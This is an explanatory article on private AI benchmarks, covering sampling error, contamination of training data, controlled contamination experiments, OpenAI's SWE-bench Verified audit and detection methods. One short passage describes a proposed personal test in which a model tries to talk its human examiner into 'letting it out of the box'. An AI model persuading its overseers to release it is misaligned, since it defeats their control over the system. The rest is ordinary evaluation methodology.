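# Private benchmarks for tracking AI progress

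## What a private benchmark is, who keeps one and why

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that testers use to compare AI systems. In a private benchmark, the tester withholds the questions, the answers or both so that the companies that build the systems cannot train on them or tune to them. Forecasters, government institutes, independent testers and the companies themselves use private benchmarks to track how fast AI is improving.

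Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. A test posted online can end up in the next model's training text, and that model may then answer the questions from memory.

### Items, scores and harnesses

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, with its answer key or scoring rule. A score is usually the share of items that a model gets right. The harness is the software that runs the model during the test. It supplies the prompts, memory and tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and limits time or spending, so a score always depends on both the model and the harness. A tester who uses a prompt badly suited to a model learns little about what the model could do with a better one, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced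 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union pool their testing methods.

A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score near its ceiling and the tester can no longer tell them apart. GLUE, a public set of language tasks, saturated within a year of its launch, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

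Scores also carry sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* is one of several works that treat the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items; *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that testers print the resulting standard error beside every score. The formula is short. Each item yields a 1 or a 0, and if the model gets a share p of them right, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). The average of n independent results has a variance n times smaller, and its square root is the standard error:

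SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.5 and 43 items, the standard error is √(0.25/43) = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. With 1,000 items it is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval covers about two standard errors on each side, so a score of 50 per cent is compatible with a true ability between 35 and 65 per cent on the small test, and between 47 and 53 per cent on the large one. Halving the error takes four times as many items. If two models took separate 43-item tests and both scored around 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 11 points, and a gap of less than about 21 points could be due to chance. When both models take the same items, the tester can subtract one model's result from the other's on each item, which usually gives a more precise comparison.

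Private tests tend to be small, because experts write many of them and experts are expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) put the usual size of such specialised tests at tens to hundreds of items per task, and they warn that the standard formula for confidence intervals fails at that size. The failure is clearest at extreme scores. If a model gets every item right on a 43-item test, the formula gives an error of zero and an interval with no width, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. In their simulations with 100 items, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 43 right out of 43, the Wilson interval runs from about 92 to 100 per cent.

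Related questions add to the uncertainty. If ten questions concern one passage of text, a model that misreads the passage may miss all ten, so the tester learns less than from ten unrelated questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* corrected for this on two popular tests and found that the true standard error can be over three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fitted a more elaborate statistical model to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that this approach often measures the uncertainty more precisely than current methods do.

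### Content and design

A benchmark can be partly private. Truong and colleagues separate a benchmark's content from its design, and a tester can publish one and withhold the other. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the method for combining item results into one number. The design is the account of what the test should measure and the evidence that its scores reflect it. Truong and colleagues describe five tests that make different choices about what to publish.

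Truong and colleagues take the SAT, a US college admissions test, as their model. The College Board keeps live questions confidential, supervises the test and forbids test-takers to disclose what they saw. It also publishes detailed specifications, the reasoning behind them, and studies of how well scores predict college grades across demographic groups. Outsiders can therefore argue about whether the SAT is a good test without seeing upcoming questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with AI has a limit. A student forgets most of the questions and can tell few people about the rest, whereas a tester who queries a commercial AI model has to send its owner the full text of every question.

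NIST's face recognition test works similarly. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs all of them on images that it often keeps secret even after the test has ended. It publishes its protocols, how often each algorithm matches two different people or fails to match two images of the same person, and analyses of how these errors vary across demographic groups. Truong and colleagues rate the design as only moderately open because outsiders know little about the details of the tasks.

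SEAL, a set of rankings from Scale AI, is the closest to fully private. Scale AI sells annotated data and evaluation services to AI developers. It has experts write the SEAL questions and excludes models that may already have been exposed to them. It doesn't publish the questions or the thresholds, only the broad categories, such as coding or mathematics, and a general description of the method. Researchers therefore cannot repeat the measurement or study the questions a model failed.

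Chatbot Arena is harder to classify as private or public. Visitors type whatever they like, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site then turns thousands of votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. The questions are effectively private because no developer knows the next prompt. But the scoring rule is also part of the benchmark, and it is public and fixed, so developers can optimize for it. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on the site and published only the strongest.

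HELM, a Stanford benchmark with 42 scenarios and seven kinds of metric, is at the open end of the range. Stanford publishes the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts, and accepts that developers can train on all of it, though part of HELM's medical version is withheld.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public, but they concede that none of their cases fully does this. Their ratings ("medium-high", "moderate") are judgements rather than measurements. Private content also makes it harder to check that a test measures mathematical reasoning, because part of the evidence is in the problems themselves, and readers who cannot see them have to trust somebody's description.

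### Grades of openness

Between full publication and full secrecy lie several arrangements, each of which leaves developers a different way to fit a model to the test.

| Grade | What the tester releases | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Questions and answers | Train on both, on purpose or by accident |
| Public with hidden answers | Questions only | Work out the answers and train on those |
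| Semi-private | Nothing, but the questions go to the model's provider during the test | Record the questions as they arrive |
| Private | Nothing, and the questions never leave the tester's control | Adjust the model after each score and try again |
| Continually renewed | Often everything, once a round is over | Train on old rounds and hope that new ones are similar |

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) also has a category for tests without published answers, but it divides private tests by purpose, into those that researchers may use on request and those that a company keeps for internal or industry-specific work. For tracking progress, the distinction between private and semi-private is more useful, though everyday usage blurs it. Most leading models run only on their owners' computers, so testers have to send their questions to the company being tested through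 an API. A test set sent this way is semi-private in practice, even if its maker calls it private. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests, is unusual in labelling one of its own tiers "semi-private".

Many testers combine public and private test sets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common arrangement with a public set on which developers can experiment freely, a private set to which they have limited access, and fresh items from time to time. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, has long worked this way. Entrants receive scores during the contest, and a hidden set decides the final ranking. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, also puts a canary in both its public and its private part, a distinctive marker that helps people spot the test in training data. A third party can audit the private part without seeing it.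 According to the documentation, the arrangement guards against contamination only for entries that the testers can run again themselves, and it does not prevent every form of gaming.

A benchmark that is continually renewed needs little or no secrecy. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models to estimate the probabilities of future events, and gathers new questions every night from prediction markets and public databases. Anyone may read the questions because the answers do not exist at the time of the test. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, concludes that this eliminates the risk of contamination. Other testers write templates from which a program generates new questions and answers for each test. Both methods limit what testers can measure. Forecasting questions can test few skills, and a template produces similar questions whose pattern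 a developer may learn.

### Who keeps private tests

Independent testers hold many of the best-known private test sets. They include companies like Scale AI and non-profit research groups such as METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A recent commercial example is *M-GATE*, the company RWS's test of grammar and translation in 30 languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) report results for 53 models on a public leaderboard that they keep updating, but they release only examples that the live test does not use. They intend to run the test continuously, partly to see whether the gap between widely spoken and rarely written languages narrows as new models appear, so the test items must stay uncontaminated for years.

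Index publishers combine many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one example, and Artificial Analysis publishes another. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, the method works because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. An inflated score on one component raises the combined number, so including withheld tests gives a publisher some protection against inflated scores on public ones.

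Governments have begun to offer testing as a service. In 2026, NIST launched a programme for AI models in general, which it calls a "sequestered testbed", meaning that developers have their models tested on data they cannot see (NIST, 2026). Participation is voluntary. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in video, and NIST's *FAQs* set out four phases for expanding the programme from a handful of tests to a large collection. NIST also warns users, more plainly than most private testers do on their leaderboards, not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, because the programme has too few datasets so far to support general conclusions.

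AI developers keep private tests to steer training and to decide when a model is ready. Companies that use AI keep them too, to find out which model best handles their contracts or customers. The public usually sees the results only when the company chooses to release them.

Individuals keep them too, and the habit is common enough among people who follow AI closely to have a name, the personal benchmark. In *New Personal AI benchmarks*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one user reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model immediately solved a favourite "private benchmark" problem, a hard version of a logic puzzle about prisoners and a light bulb. Google's Gemini had also solved it, after visible hesitation. The user regretted that the newer model's answer came too easily to show how it thought, and wanted replacement problems with richer solutions. One candidate was for the user to learn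 an unfamiliar subject with the model as tutor and then take a test in it. Another was to give the model two hours to talk its human examiner into "letting it out of the box". An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done poorly at this.

The scare quotes around "private benchmark" are apt because the set was personal but not secret. The puzzle has been on a public website since 2020, and a model may well have read a discussion of it. The programmer ezyang (2025) suggests collecting items that would be harder to find elsewhere. Whenever he asks a model to change one of his software projects, he could record the exact state of the code, then later give the same request and code to a newer model. He notes, however, that he usually asks for something in one go only when he expects the model to manage it, so most of his requests would be too easy for a test.

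Owners can learn a good deal from tests like these about how a model goes wrong in work they understand well, but the tests are poor at measuring the rate of progress. A score of 50 per cent on ten items has a standard error of 16 points, and an owner who replaces each problem as soon as a model solves it has no fixed scale for plotting a trend.

### Why they keep them

Testers who keep a private benchmark most often cite contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. An early sign came in 2023, when the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Burkert and colleagues write that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it, and that the risk grows as a benchmark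 ages. A tester who withholds the items from the start doesn't have to prove that anybody trained on them.

Gaming is any way of raising a score without raising the ability behind it, and economists have studied the incentive in other settings. Truong and colleagues model testing as a game in which the tester first sets the test and the developer then decides where to spend effort. A developer who knows exactly which tasks count can raise its score with the least effort by working only on those tasks. In a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, the principal (here the tester) hides how much each measure will count toward the final reward, so the developer has to spread its effort across all of them. Hiding the weights can work better than the best transparent scheme when the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the tester does.

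Other results in the same literature point the opposite way. Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy can make an evaluation less accurate when the evaluator does not know what the people being evaluated believe about it. Bechavod and colleagues showed that groups who pool what they have learned from past results can gain an advantage over groups who cannot. None of these papers is about language models, and Truong and colleagues drew the analogy themselves. It gives much more reason to hide some of a test from a developer who wants to game it than from one who wants to improve.

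Both worries are more serious when a benchmark is expensive to make. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 labelled contracts, which took law students and experienced attorneys to produce and cost an estimated 2 million dollars, and the mathematics test FrontierMath, for which more than 60 mathematicians helped produce about 300 problems. Publishing such a benchmark can waste the whole investment at once. In *Closed AI math benchmark*, Santilli regrets the turn to private sets in mathematics and says he would prefer to publish every problem and test only models whose training data predates it. He admits that this is impractical, since some of the best models are closed and outsiders cannot reproduce their training or confirm when their data ends.

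Some tests contain material their makers are not free to publish. The medical version of HELM withholds items to comply with health-data rules and protect patients. Organisations that lend data to NIST's new programme receive careful measurements of how leading models perform on their own problems, and NIST handles the data as controlled information.

If a test of dangerous abilities were published with its answers, it would teach readers what the tester fears a model might teach them, such as how to culture a pathogen or break into a power station's control system. The tester would therefore have to withhold it even if no model ever learned from the internet.

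Commercial motives are less often stated. A high place on a leaderboard attracts customers and investors, so evaluating models can be profitable, and a company that sells evaluations has little to sell once everyone can run them. A business that has built a good test of its own work may also see no reason to help its competitors choose a model by publishing it. Truong and colleagues say such interests contributed to the move towards private testing, alongside the stated concern about contamination.

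The last reason for keeping a benchmark private is to avoid speeding up AI progress. A public benchmark gives the whole field a shared goal, which its defenders see as a benefit. People who think AI is already advancing too fast may prefer to keep a good test of, say, scientific research ability to themselves, so that it doesn't become next year's target. The objection is that a test nobody hears about leaves the public and governments ignorant of what models can do, which is also dangerous. Publishing the scores but keeping the questions private is only a partial compromise, since developers can still learn from a leaderboard which ability to work on.

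Some of these reasons matter more to a forecaster than others. Keeping a test secret to protect patients, public safety or profit may also keep it out of models' training data, but it doesn't ensure that the test measures anything well.

### From withheld questions to forecasts

People who use private benchmarks to judge how soon AI will be able to do something rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with four premises:

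1. Published items reach the training or tuning of models and inflate their scores.
2. Withholding the items prevents this.
3. Withheld scores stay valid, in that they reflect the ability the test is meant to measure, and comparable from one model and one year to the next.
4. A trend in such scores shows when a capability will arrive.

Supporters of private benchmarks tend to treat it as nearly self-evident that publishing a benchmark inflates scores and that keeping it secret prevents this. The outline of a discussion session at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, describes contamination as no longer theoretical and proposes tests that testers continually refresh and never release. It argues that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a model has never seen the benchmark. This is logically correct, but in practice every query to a commercial model could expose the benchmark,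 and secrecy rules out only one cause of inflated scores.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five forms of contamination, and a private test set deals with one of them. Some contamination belongs to a particular run of a test, so nobody can certify its absence when the benchmark first appears. The count of five calls for some caution because the boundaries between the types are evidently hard to draw. Two outside coders who applied the scheme to published documents agreed only weakly, with a median of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.84 when a single coder repeated the exercise. The objection to private test sets still holds as long as there is more than one type.

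The validity and comparability of a private benchmark's scores depend on whoever holds the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) accepts that private benchmarks can reduce contamination but objects that they give the curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. Such tests can also stagnate once interest fades, while people go on citing them. Comparability also depends on how the test is run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers always to mark answers in the same way, but allows them to vary prompts and settings between models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. If they do, a forecaster who compares this year's score with one from two years ago is comparing different prompts and settings as well as different models, and with a private test may have no way to separate the effects.

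The final step, extrapolating from a trend to a date, works the same way for public and private tests. *WeirdML Time Horizons* illustrates this with one person's own benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured in skilled-human working time. The time horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. A full month of human work is about 167 hours, a little over two doublings away, so the trend would reach it around the start of 2027. The uncertainty in the last point alone, from 22 to 62 hours, spreads that date from September 2026 to the spring of 2027. The human times underlying the whole scale are also estimates by language models, not measurements of people doing the tasks.

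## How test questions get into training data, and how much this raises scores

The first of the four premises is that published test items get into models' training data and raise the models' scores. There is plenty of evidence that items get into training data, but they raise scores only under some conditions. In experiments, the gain has ranged from nothing to more than 50 percentage points, depending on how often each item appeared in the training data, how large the model was and what it was trained on afterwards.

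### Routes into training data

Test questions can enter a language model's training data at any stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge general collection. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of worked examples. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers.

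Test questions get into training data most directly when a tester posts the benchmark's files in a repository, because developers collect such repositories as training text. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list three other routes: blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that repeat a problem; fine-tuning sets that contain benchmark-like questions; and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher rank. They also searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. For 13.8 per cent of the questions, the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word sequences. This measures how easily a scraper could find the questions, but doesn't prove that any particular model learned from them.

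Test questions can get into training data without leaving text that matches the originals. When Yao and colleagues trained models further on translations of English tests, the models' scores on the English originals rose. Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, a practice called distillation. If the older model memorised a test, the new model can learn the questions from its output. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that even tests with restricted access can reach training data this way, and that private testing through an API can also expose the questions.

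Models can also learn from problems that merely resemble those in the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such problems in Olmo 3's published training data. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1 per cent of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the item, even if the wording differed. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems they took from Codeforces.

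These percentages may include false matches. A language model judged whether each pair matched, and with hundreds of candidates per item, even a low rate of false alarms would produce a match for most items. The researchers therefore had a stronger model check the flagged pairs again. For Codeforces, counting only the closest match to each problem lowers the share from 76 to 28 per cent. Many of the matches are also probably coincidences. One of the MBPP duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list. This standard programming exercise would be all over the internet even if nobody had ever published MBPP, so withholding a test doesn't keep material like this out of training data.

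Contamination is often accidental. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team had run filters to prevent this, and corrected the error when they heard of it. Other developers may include test items on purpose, for publicity, according to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Accidental and deliberate contamination have the same effect on a score, but they need different remedies. If testers mark their items clearly, careful developers will remove them, but dishonest developers can use the marks to find them.

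### Seen items and memorised items

Suppose a model can really solve half of the problems of some type. Its training data contained 30 per cent of the test's items, and it answers those correctly 95 per cent of the time. Its score is then

0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.635

or 63.5 per cent, which is 13.5 points too high. A rival with a true accuracy of 60 per cent and no exposure would rank below it. In general, if a is the true accuracy, s the share of items seen and r the accuracy on seen items, the inflation is s(r − a). Stronger models gain less, because they have fewer wrong answers to correct. At a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the same exposure adds only 4.5 points, so two models that really differ by 30 points would appear to differ by 21. If exposure also changes from one year's models to the next, it distorts the trend.

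The result depends heavily on the 95 per cent figure. A model updates its weights slightly after each batch of text, and later updates can erase what it learned from an item. If the model had retained only a third of the seen items and had to solve the rest as if they were new, r would be 65 per cent and the score 54.5 per cent. An auditor who finds 30 per cent of a test in the training data therefore knows s but not r.

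### Controlled experiments

To measure how much test questions in training data raise scores, researchers train smaller models themselves and control how often the questions appear in each model's data. They can't run this experiment on a commercial model because only the company that owns it can retrain it without the questions.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the full test from MATH, a public set of competition problems with 5,000 test items. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They kept the total amount of text the same, so extra copies replaced ordinary web pages. Up to about ten copies made almost no difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped close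 to the maximum.

Multiple-choice tests are more sensitive to contamination. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven such tests into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and held out 10,000 similar questions for comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Copies of each question in training | 124M parameters | 350M | 774M | 1.6B |
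|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 45 | 49 | 52 |
| 4 | 48 | 56 | 65 | 68 |
| 12 | 57 | 70 | 81 | 82 |
| 32 | 81 | 89 | 93 | 92 |
| 144 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

Four copies raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by nearly 16. The two experiments' results probably differ because, on a multiple-choice test, a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. To answer a MATH problem from memory, it has to reproduce a whole solution, which may be hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) long.

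Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies, but they usually train on more text, so the copies make up a smaller share of it. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, and 100 copies made up 2 per cent of the training text of the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues built. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the reported figure for Llama 3 70B, they would make up about 0.001 per cent. The thresholds found in small models could therefore be too high or too low for the largest ones.

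Later training on fresh text weakens the effect. A common rule of thumb, named Chinchilla after the model it was introduced with, recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice that amount, including 12 copies of each test question raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, they could no longer detect a gain. They also showed test questions four times to a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, then resumed ordinary training. The questions initially raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87 per cent of that gain disappeared within 13 per cent of the remaining training time. Many current models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, so test questions seen early in a long run may well have no effect on the final score.

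Studies disagree on how completely models forget test questions as training continues. Bordt and colleagues reported that even 144 copies of a test question no longer raised scores after the model trained on clean text equal to five more times the Chinchilla amount. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and still found a significant gain from 144 copies after the same amount of further training. It also found a gain from the smallest number of copies but none from the numbers in between, which it attributed to differences between the groups of questions. Whichever result holds, forgetting is unlikely to help much when test questions appear in fine-tuning, because little training follows.

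Fine-tuning on practice problems can even lower a contaminated model's score. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training problems, then measured how well the models predicted the text of the test solutions. Models that had seen the test fewer than ten times improved, but those that had seen it more often got worse because they forgot memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.

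In the same experiment, the gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which they interpret as evidence of pure memorisation. However, these models were far too small to do competition mathematics, and the uncontaminated ones also solved almost none of the problems. A more capable model might learn something general from the solutions it had seen.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured exposure in larger models and did more to rule out ability as an explanation. Each of the 2,048 tasks is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model sees four candidate values and an arbitrary key, and a private list determines which value goes with the key. The model can't work out the answer from the task, so it must either remember it or guess, with a 25 per cent chance of being right. Singh split the tasks into two halves and trained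 two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half, repeating every training record 32 times. He could then compare, on the same task, a version that had been trained on the relevant fact with one that had not.

| Model | Type of task | Fact not seen | Fact seen | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database query | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
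| Gemma 4 31B | Database query | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

The four gains were all statistically significant and averaged 6.3 points. The average was almost as high after Singh paraphrased the tasks, and was still 4 points when he renamed the database columns or data fields throughout. This is consistent with the MATH result, because the key and its value were the same in every version, so a model that had learned the pair could still use it.

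The gains are small given how many times the models saw the material. A model that remembered between 4 and 14 per cent of the facts and guessed the rest would be expected to gain as much. The size of the gains also depends on settings that Singh fixed beforehand, such as how strongly to apply the fine-tuning, and he trained only one model for each half of the tasks. LeakScale is good evidence that exposure by itself can raise a score but, as Singh acknowledges, it doesn't estimate how much ordinary contamination from the web has raised scores.

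The duplicates in Olmo 3's data may also raise its scores on test items that were not duplicated. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on that half rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, and it rose by the same amount on the half the model had not practised. In a more realistic version, they put four duplicates of each practised item into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised half than models trained on clean data.

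A tester who publishes half of a benchmark and withholds the rest may therefore see scores on the withheld half rise too. It is less clear whether that rise counts as inflation. With MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 did not improve on a related test, but it scored so close to chance there that the test could hardly have shown a gain. MBPP duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55 to 67 per cent, which looks like ordinary learning. Duplicates of ZebraLogic barely helped, and one kind made the model worse. The amount of duplication treated as realistic is also open to question, because the researchers estimated it from MBPP and then applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates.

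### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Evidence about the largest commercial models is less controlled. The most detailed case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI produced this version in August 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier set and keep the sound ones. It became a standard measure of progress in coding. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI set out to explain the slowdown in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

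The company selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task failed any program without a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent, close to what the leading models were already scoring.

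Some faulty tasks can't be passed through skill alone, but a model that saw the original fix in training and remembers it can still pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a detail from the release notes, that this parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software.

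OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, original repair and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model rated how much specific information the answers contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions, and people reviewed the published examples.

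All three models reproduced material from the benchmark. GPT-5.2, given an identifier and a fragment of the description, returned the exact condition the programmers had added to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function, and quoted four lines of the code and the programmers' comment above them. Gemini 3 Flash, given only an identifier, returned details of the task and the fix, including the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers.

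The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks, because the fragment specified that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which already suggested half of the repair. The other half, a similar check on the password, is better evidence. The quotation from Claude and the line numbers from Gemini are hard to explain without memorization. The audit establishes that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, and it supports the claim that their scores were inflated. But OpenAI published only examples, with no count of how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce and no estimate of how many points exposure had added.

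OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, because the same questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, though it admits that this test is also imperfect. It also called for more privately written tests. Keeping the choice of 500 tasks secret would not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because the underlying bug reports, fixes and release notes were public before the benchmark was made and would still have been in the training data.

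### Detecting contamination

Developers usually look for test questions by breaking each one into overlapping sequences, searching the training data for them, and removing the documents that match. OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This kind of search misses paraphrases and translations, and it can wrongly flag a famous quotation. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent. All the filters together removed 11 per cent for Codeforces and less than 1 per cent for MBPP. Outsiders can rarely run even this kind of search, because most companies don't release their training data.

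A canary is a long random string that the tester puts in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. This filtering fails when somebody copies a question without the string, or when a developer ignores it. If a model can complete the string, a document containing it was probably in the training data, though that document may be a page that discusses the benchmark and includes none of its questions. OpenAI recommends combining canaries with password protection, which at least stops automatic scrapers.

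Likelihood tests require access to the model but not to its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and text from its training tends to receive higher probabilities. One common test, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in an item, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words and memorised text doesn't. Another, by Oren and colleagues, compares the published order of a benchmark's questions with random shuffles. If the model wasn't trained on the file, any order is equally likely to get the highest probability, so the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being more probable than all of 99 shuffles. The shuffle test detects nothing if the developer shuffled the questions before training, and the probabilities that both tests require are unavailable for many commercial models.

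Further training can also make contamination harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on clean problems had this effect for every detection method they tried, while contaminated models kept much of their advantage in scores. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a modern reasoning model is uncontaminated, because such models have normally had a lot of this training.

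Researchers can also test for memorisation by asking a model to fill in missing parts of a question. Reddy and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options in each MMLU question and asked six models to supply it. On average, the models gave the exact wording 14 per cent of the time, which suggests memorisation because a model can seldom deduce a particular wrong answer. Their headline figure, that 72.5 per cent of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less convincing. It includes questions in which the model only had to supply one missing word, and a well-read person could often do that from the context.

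All of these methods look for signs that test questions were in the training data, but a forecaster needs to know how much this raised the score. Comparing scores on a public test with scores on a newly written copy, such as GSM1k, gives a more direct estimate.

### Publishing tests in a form that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing test questions, instead of keeping them secret, in a form that a model can answer but not train on. A language model learns by predicting each token in a text from those before it, so training requires the tokens themselves. To answer a question, the model first converts it into lists of numbers, called keys and values, and stores them in a cache. It can then answer using only the cache and one further set of numbers for the last token, without the words. The tester would publish those numbers for every question, with the answers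 in plain text. An answer such as "42" teaches a model little without the question.

For this to work, the encoding needs three properties. Recovering the questions must be impractical, a model must answer the encoded questions about as well as the originals, and the encoding for one model must be convertible for others, because each model has its own internal numbers. The researchers suggest encoding a benchmark for a few widely used "anchor" models and translating from those. Other work has connected parts of separately trained networks with little loss of performance, which suggests translation may be possible. But the researchers have not built such a benchmark, and a small translation error could distort a comparison between two models whose scores are a few points apart.

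The proposal works only if the questions are hard to recover from the cache, and they may not be. Existing attacks can reconstruct text from a cache when the model uses an older design of the attention mechanism, the part that uses the keys and values, but they work much less well on the designs common today. A simpler attack may be to tell the model to repeat the question, since a model that can answer a question from its cache can presumably also repeat it. The researchers suggest adding noise or withholding the anchor model's weights, but withholding the weights would again require everyone to trust a gatekeeper. The encoding itself also requires some trust, because outsiders can no longer read the questions and check them for faults.

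Storage is a smaller obstacle. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes for one 7-billion-parameter model, and compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes. The method suits single questions with fixed answers. It works poorly for tests where the model acts, observes the result and acts again, because the tester can't encode in advance a conversation that depends on what the model does. It also wouldn't help with a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, because the original bug reports and fixes would still be online in plain text.

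## Tuning to a test without seeing its questions

Withholding a test's questions keeps them out of training data for as long as they stay secret, but it doesn't prevent inflated scores. Developers can still adjust a model after each score and test it again, try many versions and publish only the best result, or train on material that resembles the hidden questions.

### Learning from repeated scores

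A score on a hidden test is a fair estimate of ability if nobody used the test to build the model. The estimate becomes biased once a developer keeps a change because it raised the score, since some changes help only with those particular questions. Fitting a model to a test set through feedback from its scores is called adaptive overfitting, and developers often do it without meaning to.

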